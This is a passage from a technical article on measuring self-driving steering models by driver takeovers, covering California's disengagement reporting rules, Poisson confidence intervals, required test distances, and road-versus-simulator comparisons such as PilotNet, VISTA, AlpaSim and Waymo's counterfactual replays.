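Apple then reported 118 miles per disengagement for 2019 and 145 for 2020. The 2019 figure is about a hundred times better than 1.1 miles but about seventeen times worse than 2,005 miles. Fortune interprets the rise from 118 to 145 as a sign that the technology improved in these test settings, which may be right if Apple used the same counting rule and similar routes in both years. But Apple reported only 64 disengagements for 2019 and 130 for 2020, so chance could explain part of the difference.

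MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) says that comparisons of companies' disengagement counts fail because there was no reporting standard. Each company decided what counted as a disengagement and which ones to report. Apple also called its own approach conservative, so its drivers may have taken over some of the time because they were told to be cautious. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" for much the same reason.

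The companies also criticized the disengagement reports. Fenwick, a law firm, collected their complaints, including one from a chief executive who called the reports "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo tweeted that the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology. Yet in its 2019 post, Waymo presented its falling disengagement rate as evidence that its cars were getting better at handling a wide range of situations. The companies are right that the reports did not allow a fair comparison between them, though they also have an obvious interest in rejecting a public ranking.

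When the California DMV released the reports for December 2024 to November 2025, which cover more than nine million miles, it too warned, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that they were not meant for comparing companies. The reports also leave out driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation and under a deployment permit, which a company needs once it moves beyond testing. If a company moves its best cars from testing to deployment, their miles are no longer counted in the reports, and its published rate may get worse.

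### What California requires now

California has since dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says they did not provide meaningful safety insights because companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The definition quoted by The Robot Report is narrower, counting a takeover only after a failure or when safety required it. If the wording could support both readings, that may explain why companies reported such different numbers.

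The new rule that California DMV adopted requires a company testing with a driver on board to report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) define the failure as a malfunction in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work.

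Companies must send these reports every month, with the date, time and coordinates of each event and a plain-language description of its cause. They must include a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended harmlessly. A separate monthly report gives the miles each car drove in autonomous mode, so anyone can still calculate a distance per reported takeover. That figure won't be comparable with the old series, because the reported events are different.

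The regulations took effect on 28 April 2026, according to *USA*, a regulatory notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. The reporting duties began 120 days later, on 26 August, so September 2026 is the first full month of required reporting.

The new definition works well for a dead camera or a crashed program. It is less clear whether a company should report a takeover when an end-to-end model runs normally but steers towards the verge because it has misread a shadow. There is a good argument for reporting it, because the definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and companies can enter a software issue as the cause. But a company could also argue that nothing malfunctioned. If the driver took over as a precaution and the model might have recovered, the event probably doesn't count. For steering models, the rule may therefore exclude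 some of the most useful warnings as well as many false alarms.

### Cars that customers supervise

California's reports don't cover the driver-assistance systems that people can buy. The industry body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the reports start at Level 3. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to intervene. A Level 2 car can drive millions of miles in the state without any of its takeovers appearing in the reports, even if its steering comes from the same kind of network as a test car's.

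Owners can count their own takeovers and pool the counts, covering far more distance than a research group could. But owners decide what to log. Suppose a group drives 100,000 km with 200 serious takeovers, or 500 km per takeover. If its members log every takeover but only half of the uneventful distance, the result will be close to 250 km. If they log all the distance but forget half of the takeovers, it will be 1,000 km. People who volunteer may also be unusually keen on the system or annoyed with it, and they choose when to switch it on. An independent tester with a fixed route and a complete log avoids most of these problems but covers much less distance.

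Anyone publishing such figures will want to separate "critical" takeovers from the rest, since owners also take over to choose a different lane or because they are in a hurry. But as with Apple's "important" disengagements, the person applying the label decides afterwards what would have happened. Defining the category by things a camera or sensor can record, such as a wheel over the line or a red light passed, helps. California's new reporting on hard braking takes this approach, so two testers with the same data would get the same count. In the version the DMV described in February 2026, companies would report any braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

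Owners also understand their job differently from professional safety drivers. When Witt and colleagues interviewed their participants after the drive, some believed that they were not responsible for the driving or did not have to watch the road all the time. This was more common among people who had never used such a system. Every participant reacted quickly when the car drifted, but they knew they were in a study and had a safety driver beside them. A low takeover rate among customers could mean that the system rarely errs or that customers let more of its errors pass.

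### The case for counting takeovers

Jahangirova and colleagues say that miles driven and the frequency of interventions are not enough to demonstrate safety and are too coarse to describe how well a car drives. For example, a car that weaves gently within its lane for an hour and a car that holds a perfect line both finish with no interventions.

Counting interventions tests the whole system, because a dirty camera, a slow computer or a sluggish steering motor can all affect where the car goes. The safety driver can also notice failures that nobody defined in advance. For example, a safety driver will take over if the model steers smoothly into a closed lane, but a margin count will not include this failure if the recording contains no closed lane.

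Individual takeovers may be more useful to a developer than the takeover rate. Waymo calls disengagements on new territory "a good thing" because each one reveals a problem with the car. Engineers can use a log of the video and steering commands from the seconds before each takeover to see where to look for problems, even if the driver was too cautious half the time.

The intervention rate is most useful when testers change only the model. They can have the same driver test two models on the same route in similar weather, without telling the driver which one is steering, and count interventions in both logs by the same written rule. The driver's caution will still affect both counts, but should do so in roughly the same way.

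## How many kilometres an intervention rate needs

The same model can have very different intervention rates on two runs of the same route, even with the same counting rule. At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Tampuu and colleagues tested a model that steers using images from a laser scanner (LiDAR). They drove it at night over 4.3 km of rally road in both directions, then repeated the run. The safety driver intervened eight times on one run and three times on the other, or once every 1.0 km and once every 2.8 km. The conditions or the driver's caution may have changed, but chance alone could also explain the difference.

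### Takeovers as random events

Statisticians usually treat rare events such as takeovers as a Poisson process. If a test should produce μ takeovers on average, the probability of getting exactly k is

P(k) = e<sup>−μ</sup> μᵏ / k!

Here μ = D/d, where D is the distance driven and d is the model's true distance per intervention, meaning the average over unlimited driving under the same conditions. Suppose d is 4 km and D is 8 km, so μ is 2. About one test in seven will then have no interventions, and another one in seven will have four or more.

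The Poisson model assumes that two events practically never happen at the same moment, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to the distance, and that one event does not make another more or less likely (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

Road tests often break the assumption of a constant rate. In snow, the Tartu models drove reasonably well in the forest but left the road between open fields. On a fixed route this has little effect on the calculation, because every run includes the same forest and fields. Changes between runs are more serious, because if the light or the driver's mood alters the rate from day to day, the counts will vary more than the formula predicts and intervals based on it will be too narrow.

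One takeover can also lead to another, because a driver who has just had a fright may take over sooner for the next few kilometres. If takeovers always came in pairs, eight of them would give only as much information as four independent ones. On repeated laps, a model that fails on one bend will probably fail there every time. A hundred kilometres on the same short road can therefore give a precise rate for that road but little information about other roads.

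In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call independence between successive decisions by the same software "only approximate, at best". They recommend checking how much a safety claim changes when the assessor is not certain of independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives cautious confidence limits for an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent.

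### What one count can show

An exact 95% interval contains every expected count that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. At the lower limit, μ<sub>L</sub>, a test would produce k or more takeovers only 2.5 per cent of the time. At the upper limit, μ<sub>U</sub>, it would produce k or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. A spreadsheet can find both from the chi-squared distribution:

μ<sub>L</sub> = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

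μ<sub>U</sub> = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

The first number in each bracket is the cumulative probability and the second is the degrees of freedom. For two interventions, the limits are 0.242 and 7.22. Dividing the distance driven by each limit gives the range for the distance per intervention. One camera model needed two interventions in 8.46 km, so its true distance per intervention could be anywhere from 1.2 to 35 km.

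| Run | Distance | Takeovers | Distance per intervention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model 1 | 8.46 km | 2 | 4.2 km | 1.2 to 35 km |
| Camera model 2 | 8.36 km | 4 | 2.1 km | 0.8 to 7.7 km |
| Camera model 3 | 8.39 km | 7 | 1.2 km | 0.6 to 3.0 km |
| LiDAR model 2, first night run | 8.22 km | 8 | 1.0 km | 0.5 to 2.4 km |
| LiDAR model 2, second night run | 8.38 km | 3 | 2.8 km | 1.0 to 13.5 km |
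| LiDAR model 3, snow | 7.70 km | 34 | 0.23 km | 0.16 to 0.33 km |

The runs are almost equally long, but the interval's upper limit is thirty times its lower limit in the first row and only twice its lower limit in the last. Precision depends on the number of takeovers, so the better a model drives, the further testers have to go to measure its takeover rate.

A drive without takeovers gives only an upper limit on the model's takeover rate. If μ takeovers are expected, the probability of seeing none is e<sup>−μ</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when μ is 3.0. By this "rule of three", after a distance D without a takeover, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/D. A LiDAR model that had seen the test road in training drove 8.44 km without a takeover, which shows only that its rate is below about one per 2.8 km. To show with the same confidence that a model needs less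 than one takeover per 100 km, testers would have to drive 300 km without any.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses the same calculation in an example for automatic emergency braking. ISO 21448 is the international standard on hazards from driving functions that work as designed but not well enough. Betschinske and colleagues also warn against extending a test after a failure. Suppose a tester plans 30 km without a takeover to show a rate below one per 10 km, but the driver takes over once. The tester might then continue to 47.4 km, where a single takeover would meet the same 95 per cent confidence level. A model with a true rate of exactly one takeover per 10 km has a 5 per cent chance of passing the original test, but a 7.6 per cent chance if the tester always extends the test after a single takeover.

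### Comparing two models

Camera model 1 needed two takeovers and camera model 3 needed seven, over nearly equal distances. If their true rates were the same, each of the nine takeovers would be equally likely to fall to either model, like nine tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.18

Two equally good models would differ this much in almost one comparison out of five, so the test does not show that model 1 is better. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.23 for the two night runs, so chance could explain the drop from eight takeovers to three. Short tests can still detect very large differences. LiDAR model 2 needed two takeovers on the route in autumn and 22 in snow, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

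If one model's true rate is half the other's, it should account for a third of all takeovers when both drive the same distance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of takeovers the testers need in total is roughly

n = (1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (½ − p)², with p = 1/3

This comes to about 70 interventions, 47 of which should occur with the worse model. Each model must therefore drive about 47 times the average distance the worse model covers between interventions.

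| Worse model's true distance per intervention | Distance each model must drive |
|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 56 km |
| 4.2 km | 200 km |
| 100 km | 4,700 km |
| 1,000 km | 47,000 km |

Developers often hope for smaller improvements than a halving. Detecting a rate that is 20 per cent lower takes about 630 takeovers.

### From takeovers to deaths

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the human rate in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the probability of a death in any one mile, the probability of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, the required distance is therefore

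n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

At 95 per cent confidence, this requires 275 million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

A test without any deaths is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, testers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing this, or 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone "cannot provide sufficient evidence for demonstrating autonomous vehicle safety". They treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen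 from 1.73 in 1994, so even these distances are underestimates.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, while Waymo reports 170.7 million miles with no human driver by December 2025. A large company could therefore reach 275 million miles, but only after putting its cars into service, whereas RAND asked what testers could show beforehand. Even with no deaths, 170.7 million miles would only show a death rate below about 1.75 per 100 million miles.

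Measuring a takeover rate requires much less driving. If a model needs a takeover every 4.2 km, about 400 km of driving gives 96 takeovers, enough to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. But a takeover rate does not measure how often people die. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 links dangerous behaviour to harm by multiplying the rate of that behaviour by three probabilities: that the situation could cause harm, that nobody can control it, and that the result is severe. If a car steers dangerously once per 1,000 km and these probabilities are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/50, it causes severe harm once per 50 million km. A steering test measures none of the three probabilities, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold.

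### Whether old kilometres still count

All these calculations assume that the model stays the same while testers accumulate the kilometres. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that tests can support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software.

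The problem is particularly hard for end-to-end models because retraining can change every weight in the network, so engineers can't point to a part that stayed the same. Even a small change outside the network can matter. Tampuu and colleagues found that moving the edge of the input image one pixel left or right noticeably changed their car's position on the road.

If a team drives 500 km a week, updates its model every week and discards the old results, it can never show a rate better than one takeover per 167 km, however good the model is. If it keeps the old results, it assumes that no update made the model worse.

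One alternative is a growth model, which fits a trend to the failure rate across versions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) fits a similar model to two years of Californian reports to plan further tests. But a smooth trend does not rule out one bad update, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts such forecasts for planning but not for judging safety.

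Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting old evidence in part. In their example, a car's software stays the same while driving conditions change from winter to summer. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, so the method searches for the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test results come in.

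The researchers calculate how confident one can be that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence is 84.4 per cent. A further 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raise it to about 89.9 per cent. The researchers estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added.

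Much of that confidence comes from the assessor's starting beliefs. Without them, 200 failure-free scenarios would support the claim with only 18 per cent confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An assessor of a retrained steering model would need good grounds to believe that it is no worse than the old version, and testers usually drive the new version to find that out.

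### Why short road tests weaken correlations

Chance also affects studies that compare offline scores with takeovers. Suppose an offline score predicts every model's true takeover rate perfectly. Testers drive many models for 8.5 km each, and the models are split equally among four groups with expected counts of 2, 4, 6 and 8 takeovers. The variance of these expected counts is 5. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so chance adds another 5 on average and accounts for half the variance in the observed counts.

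If V is the variance of the expected counts and m is their mean, the correlation that testers can expect to observe is approximately

r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> × √( V / (V + m) )

For the 8.5 km test, the square root is 0.71, so even the perfect score would correlate with the counts at only about 0.71.

| Distance per model | Expected takeovers | Observed if the true correlation is 1 | Observed if the true correlation is 0.8 |
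|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 km | 2 to 8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 34 km | 8 to 32 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 136 km | 32 to 128 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

These are averages over many models. In a study of a dozen models, the observed correlation can also come out too high by luck.

The loss is small when a study includes some very bad models, because the models' counts then differ by far more than chance would explain. It is largest among good models, where developers most need help choosing. The three Tartu camera models needed two, four and seven takeovers. Three runs of a single model would vary at least this much about one time in four, so an offline score that did not rank the three models in that order might still be good.

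When takeovers are few, distance per intervention is noisier than the number of interventions. LiDAR model 2 needed two takeovers on one day and none on the next. Tampuu and colleagues entered the run without takeovers as 10 km per intervention, so their correlation pairs the same offline scores with both 4.2 km and 10 km. Takeovers per kilometre would have been a better choice, because a run without takeovers then counts as zero and doesn't need a made-up distance.

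## Simulated interventions

Road tests are expensive, and their results become less useful with each new version of a model. Developers therefore also let models steer a virtual car, usually through a recording of a real road, and write a rule for when a safety driver would have taken over. Each time the car meets the rule's condition, the software logs a simulated intervention and puts the car back in its lane. The model's steering affects the images it gets next, as it does on the road. Unlike in a road test, testers can rerun everything overnight, and the count doesn't depend on how cautious a driver is.

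### The DAVE-2 simulator

Bojarski and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator before putting them in a car. They used recordings of people driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey, covering about three hours and 100 miles of highways, local roads and residential streets. Because people don't always drive in the middle of the lane, the team marked the lane centre for every frame by hand. The simulator then repeats these steps:

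1. The software takes the next video frame and shifts and rotates it to approximate the view from the virtual car's position.
2. The network receives this image and outputs a steering command.
3. A mathematical model of the vehicle uses the command to work out the car's new position and heading.
4. If the car is now more than one metre from the lane centre, the software counts an intervention and resets the car to the marked position and direction.

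To shift the image, the software treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This works well for the road surface but distorts anything that stands up from it, such as poles, trees and other cars.

The team assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds, long enough for a person to take control, re-centre the car and restart the system. They calculated the share of time the network could drive, which they called autonomy, as

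autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100

Ten interventions in ten minutes give an autonomy score of 90 per cent. A score of 98 per cent means one intervention every five minutes. Over the 100 miles of test recordings, that would be 36 interventions, or one every 2.8 miles.

DAVE-2's 98 per cent on the road, which leaves out lane changes and turns, is a measured share of time rather than a result of this formula. It could mean one six-second takeover every five minutes or one 30-second takeover every 25 minutes. The safety driver decided when to take over on the road, whereas the simulator used the one-metre rule. Bojarski and colleagues do not report an autonomy score from the simulator, so their results cannot show how closely the two percentages agree.

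The car also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without a takeover. At 60 mph this takes ten minutes. A car that needed a takeover every five minutes on average would still have about a one in seven chance of driving that long without one.

### The one-metre rule

The one-metre rule is more lenient in narrower lanes. A car 1.9 m wide has 90 cm to spare on each side of a 3.7 m motorway lane, so it is 10 cm over the line when it is one metre off centre. In a 3 m lane on a residential street, it is already 45 cm over the line at that point, and most safety drivers would have taken over sooner. The rule also does not account for the car's direction, so a car that is 1.1 m off centre and on its way back fails even though one that is 90 cm off centre and heading for the verge passes.

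The reset can inflate the count. If a model drifts one metre off centre every three seconds in a nine-second bend, the simulator counts three interventions and the formula deducts 18 seconds, giving an autonomy of −100 per cent. On the road, a driver who took over after three seconds and kept control for six would steer through the rest of the bend, so the log would show one intervention.

NVIDIA later changed both the rule and the score. By 2020 its network, now called PilotNet, produced a planned path instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller followed the path. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a new simulator, the Augmented Resimulator, which still shifts recorded images but counts a failure when any wheel touches the edge of the lane. They had people label both lane edges in the test recordings. They explain that measuring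 the distance from the human's path can fail on a wide road or when the human was not driving in the middle of the lane.

The team's main score became the mean distance between failures, which is calculated the same way as distance per intervention. It shows progress among good models much more clearly than a percentage does. An early PilotNet drove about 10 km between takeovers on the Garden State Parkway, and the best version in 2020 drove about 500 km on highways. At 100 km/h and six seconds per takeover, their scores under the old formula would have been 98.3 and 99.97 per cent.

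The highway figure leaves out places where roads split or merge. On one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, PilotNet needed one highway takeover in about 1,300 km, some of it at night or in heavy rain. Because there was only one takeover, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 230 km to more than 50,000 km per takeover. The trip is therefore consistent with one takeover per 500 km but can't confirm that rate.

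Bojarski and colleagues also measured how closely the virtual car kept to the lane centre:

precision = 100 × (1 m − RMS distance from lane centre) / 1 m

RMS, or root mean square, is an average that gives large deviations extra weight. In simulation, PilotNet typically scored 80 per cent, an RMS deviation of 20 cm, and human drivers scored 66 per cent, or 34 cm. A third score, comfort, falls as the car's sideways acceleration changes more abruptly. PilotNet and human drivers both scored around 80 for comfort. This score also drops when a car enters a curve, even if it is driving perfectly, so comfort scores are only comparable on the same route.

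### When the simulator score rose and driving got worse

For several years, versions of PilotNet that did better in the simulator also did better on the road. For example, when the team gave the network more detailed images of the distant road, its simulated distance between failures rose by 50 per cent, and in the car it stopped swerving where lanes split.

In mid-2019 the simulated distance between failures kept rising while the car became less stable on the road. The first clue to the cause came by chance. Some recordings of lane changes had been included in the tests by mistake, and networks trained only to stay in their lane followed the human driver perfectly into the next lane. They could not have predicted the lane changes from the road, so they must have been getting the information from somewhere else in the images.

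Shifting a recorded image sideways to move the viewpoint distorts it. A lamp post leans, for example, and the lean reveals how far the view has moved from the recorded one. NVIDIA had made its off-centre training images the same way and labelled them with steering that led back to the human's path. A network could therefore learn to correct the shift from the distortion alone, without using the road. This kept it close to the human's path in the simulator and earned it a high score, but the images in a real car are not shifted and so lack this cue.

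Bojarski and colleagues devised a test for this. A person drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network then drove in simulations of both recordings. A network that uses the road should take the same line each time, while one that uses the distortions will drift towards the human's side. The team calculated the effect as

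score = ½ × | (y<sub>L</sub> − ȳ) / h<sub>L</sub> + (y<sub>R</sub> − ȳ) / h<sub>R</sub> | × 100%

Here y<sub>L</sub> and y<sub>R</sub> are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the left and right recordings, ȳ is their mean, and h<sub>L</sub> and h<sub>R</sub> are the human's distances. Distances to the left are positive. If the human drove one metre to each side and the network half a metre, the score is 50 per cent. A network that always drives 30 cm to the left scores zero, because its position doesn't depend on the recording.

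Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50 per cent. When the team changed the target to the lane centre, the scores fell below 5 per cent and the networks drove very well on the road. Human drivers wander to either side of the centre, so the distortion no longer shows where the target is.

The team had been choosing the network designs that did best in the simulator, which selected for the fault. Looking at the images would not have been enough to find it, because networks also picked up pixel-level traces that people can't see. The same objection applies to the 2016 simulator, which also shifted test images by the same method as the training images.

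### The Tartu replay

For *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, the Estonian group at Tartu drove six steering models in both directions on the 4.3 km rally road, then tested them on the same road in VISTA, a simulator that also re-projects recorded video to match the virtual car's position. They counted a crash when the car was more than two metres from the recorded path, and restarted it two seconds further down the road. The models shared one basic network but produced the steering angle in different ways. The table gives averages over three runs of about 20 minutes each.

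| Model | Interventions on the road | Crashes in VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (outputs one angle) | 1.7 | 0 |
| Energy-based (scores candidate angles) | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Classification (chooses among ranges of angles) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Energy-based, smoothed over time | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Mixture density (outputs several weighted guesses) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Energy-based, trained with softened targets | 4.7 | 3.0 |

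The correlation between the two columns is 0.875. Across all 17 models the group tested, it was 0.83, or 0.84 when calculated from the models' ranks. This is good evidence that a simple replay can rank models on a quiet road.

There are two reasons to expect a weaker correlation elsewhere. First, the researchers chose the recording that agreed best with their road results. They attribute the good match to similar weather and vegetation, but testers who use a simulator before a road test have no road results to guide that choice. Second, the road counts are small. Over three runs, the six models needed between 5 and 14 interventions each, and six equally good models would vary at least this much about two times in five. The correlation among the six may therefore be partly due to chance.

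Simulated runs of the same model gave almost identical counts. The classification model crashed once in each of its three VISTA runs but needed one, seven and one interventions on the road. Repeating a simulation therefore does not show how much a model's performance varies with the light, the weather or the safety driver.

The researchers acknowledge that intervening at two metres may be too early or too late to match a real takeover. The restart after a crash also matters because, at 40 km/h, the car skips about 22 metres, which may take it past the rest of a difficult bend.

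### Reconstructed and generated roads

Newer simulators avoid the flat-ground assumption through neural reconstruction, which uses camera and laser recordings to build a three-dimensional model of the scene and then renders the view from wherever the virtual car is. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim works this way. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it renders a new image from the car's current position at every step and uses a map and a model of the ground to check for collisions, driving off the road and driving in the wrong lane. By contrast, the first version of NAVSIM lets a model plan only once from recorded images, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes it as open-loop.

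According to NVIDIA's *Building Autonomous Vehicles That Reason with NVIDIA Alpamayo*, AlpaSim came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. They total about five hours of driving, but each scene is too short to show an error that builds up over a minute.

In *Sim2Val* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared a simulator of this kind with real driving. They took 138 real drives through intersections and 75 along curvy roads, all with the same driving system, and repeated each one in the simulator. The correlation between simulation and road was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

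They used this to get more out of a small number of road tests. On the road, the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections was 10.6 m. The simulator showed that these 138 drives had more room than a further 781 simulated ones, so the team lowered its estimate to 9.6 m. If n is the number of paired drives, k the number of extra simulated ones and ρ the correlation, the variance of such an estimate is

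(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k / (k + n)) × Var(F)

where Var(F) is the variance of the road measurements. In this case, the variance fell by 83 per cent. Without the simulator, the team would have needed about 807 road drives for the same precision.

This correlation is across scenes rather than models, so it shows that junctions that were tight on the road were also tight in the simulator, but not that the simulator would rank two driving systems correctly. A simulator that added 30 cm to every measurement would produce the same correlation. The method also estimates averages, as Luo and colleagues point out, whereas safety depends heavily on rare events.

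*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) measures the gap more directly, as the distance a car's simulated path drifts from the path the same software drove on the road. Its tests cover 50 clips in which the car follows another vehicle or another vehicle cuts in. As a baseline, the researchers replace the rendered images with what the car's software detected on the real drive. Any extra drift with rendered images must come from the images or from how the software interprets them.

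Other simulators use a world model, a network that generates the camera images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares one with AlpaSim's usual renderer by testing several driving models with the same traffic, physics and starting positions. This isolates the renderer's effect on the score, but it would still take a road test to show which renderer is closer to reality.

In simulated tests, realistic images may matter more than realistic vehicle physics. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small model car on indoor tracks with a simulated copy. It also tested two mixed setups, in which the real car moved while its driving system received either fully simulated images or real images with virtual obstacles added. Differences in the images changed the system's behaviour more than differences in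 how the car responded to commands, and the setup that added virtual obstacles to real images came closest to the real tests. Results from a model car in a laboratory may not carry over to a motorway, but the finding is consistent with NVIDIA's experience with PilotNet.

Few such comparisons exist for full-size cars in traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real intersections in a simulator, explains that its developers had not made one because the same vehicles will never meet in the same way twice, and controlling the traffic artificially could endanger other road users. The Tartu group avoided most of this difficulty by testing on a road with very little traffic.

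Traffic also causes problems in the simulator. In the AlpaSim tests reported by *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, other road users replay their recorded movements. If the virtual car slows down where the recorded car didn't, the car behind won't brake, and the simulator may record a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. Replayed traffic can also hide danger, because a car that swerved to avoid the recorded car will swerve again wherever the virtual car is. The problem is smaller for models that only steer, since the virtual car can keep to the recorded speed.

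### Replaying a takeover without the human

Testers can also use simulation to estimate what would have happened in a real takeover if the safety driver had waited, which the log doesn't show. They start the simulation at the moment of the takeover and let the software keep driving. This is called counterfactual simulation.

Schwall and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before each disengagement, together with the recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. They used the software version the car was running at the time, because later versions had been improved using what was learned from these events.

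Waymo then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap did not automatically count as a collision. Suppose the operator sees that a pedestrian on the pavement isn't going to cross and drives on, but in the simulation the software slows down. The car behind never had to brake on the road, so its recorded path passes through the slower simulated car. In such cases Waymo replaced the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

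More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In 27 of the others, the operator had prevented a contact, and in two, a real contact would have been worse without the operator. Waymo counted these as 29 simulated contacts. It added 18 real ones, including one from 65,000 miles of driving without an operator, for a total of 47. Waymo judged that none of the 47 would have caused severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight, including five simulated contacts, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

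If 29 contacts are less than 0.1 per cent of disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. This is far more frequent than Waymo's 2018 rate in California because Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated driving, whatever the reason. Simulated contacts occurred about once every 210,000 miles. Counting all takeovers, rather than only those that prevented a contact, therefore raises the rate about a thousandfold.

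The result of a simulation depends on how the other drivers are assumed to react. If Waymo's car brakes hard at 54 km/h with another car 20 metres behind, and both can brake equally hard, a following driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds travels 12 metres before braking and stops in time. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds travels 24 metres and hits the car. Waymo's model gives a single response for each situation, so the simulation would show either a collision or no collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some harmless simulations might have been real collisions, for instance if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest that assigning probabilities to the outcomes could improve the method. Waymo built the reaction model and ran the simulations itself, so an outside assessor would want to rerun them with slower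 drivers.

None of the real or simulated contacts involved leaving the road or hitting a fixed object. These outcomes matter most for a model that only follows a lane, and they are easier to replay because ditches and fixed objects don't react to the car. But a camera-based model needs images from places the car never reached because the human took over and steered it elsewhere. Testers have to shift or reconstruct these images, and an error in them could make the model appear to recover when it would have left the road, or the reverse.

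## Why recorded-drive errors and interventions come apart

A model that passes nearly every frame of a recording can still need frequent takeovers, while one with many misses can drive a long way without any. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cites research that attributes this gap to the different images a model sees once it steers and to the difference between matching a human's output and driving well. These two explanations cover several separate mechanisms, each of which needs a different test.

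### Small errors that persist

Suppose a model's steering is off by the same small angle in every frame and nothing corrects it. Let δ be the error at the road wheels in radians, v the speed and L the wheelbase. In the kinematic bicycle model, the error adds a curvature of about δ/L to the car's path, since the tangent of a small angle is almost equal to the angle. The car's direction therefore changes by vδ/L every second, and after t seconds the car is pointing away from the right direction by

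ψ = vδt / L

A car that points ψ off course moves sideways at a speed of about vψ. Adding up this movement from the start to time t gives the sideways drift:

y = v²δt² / (2L)

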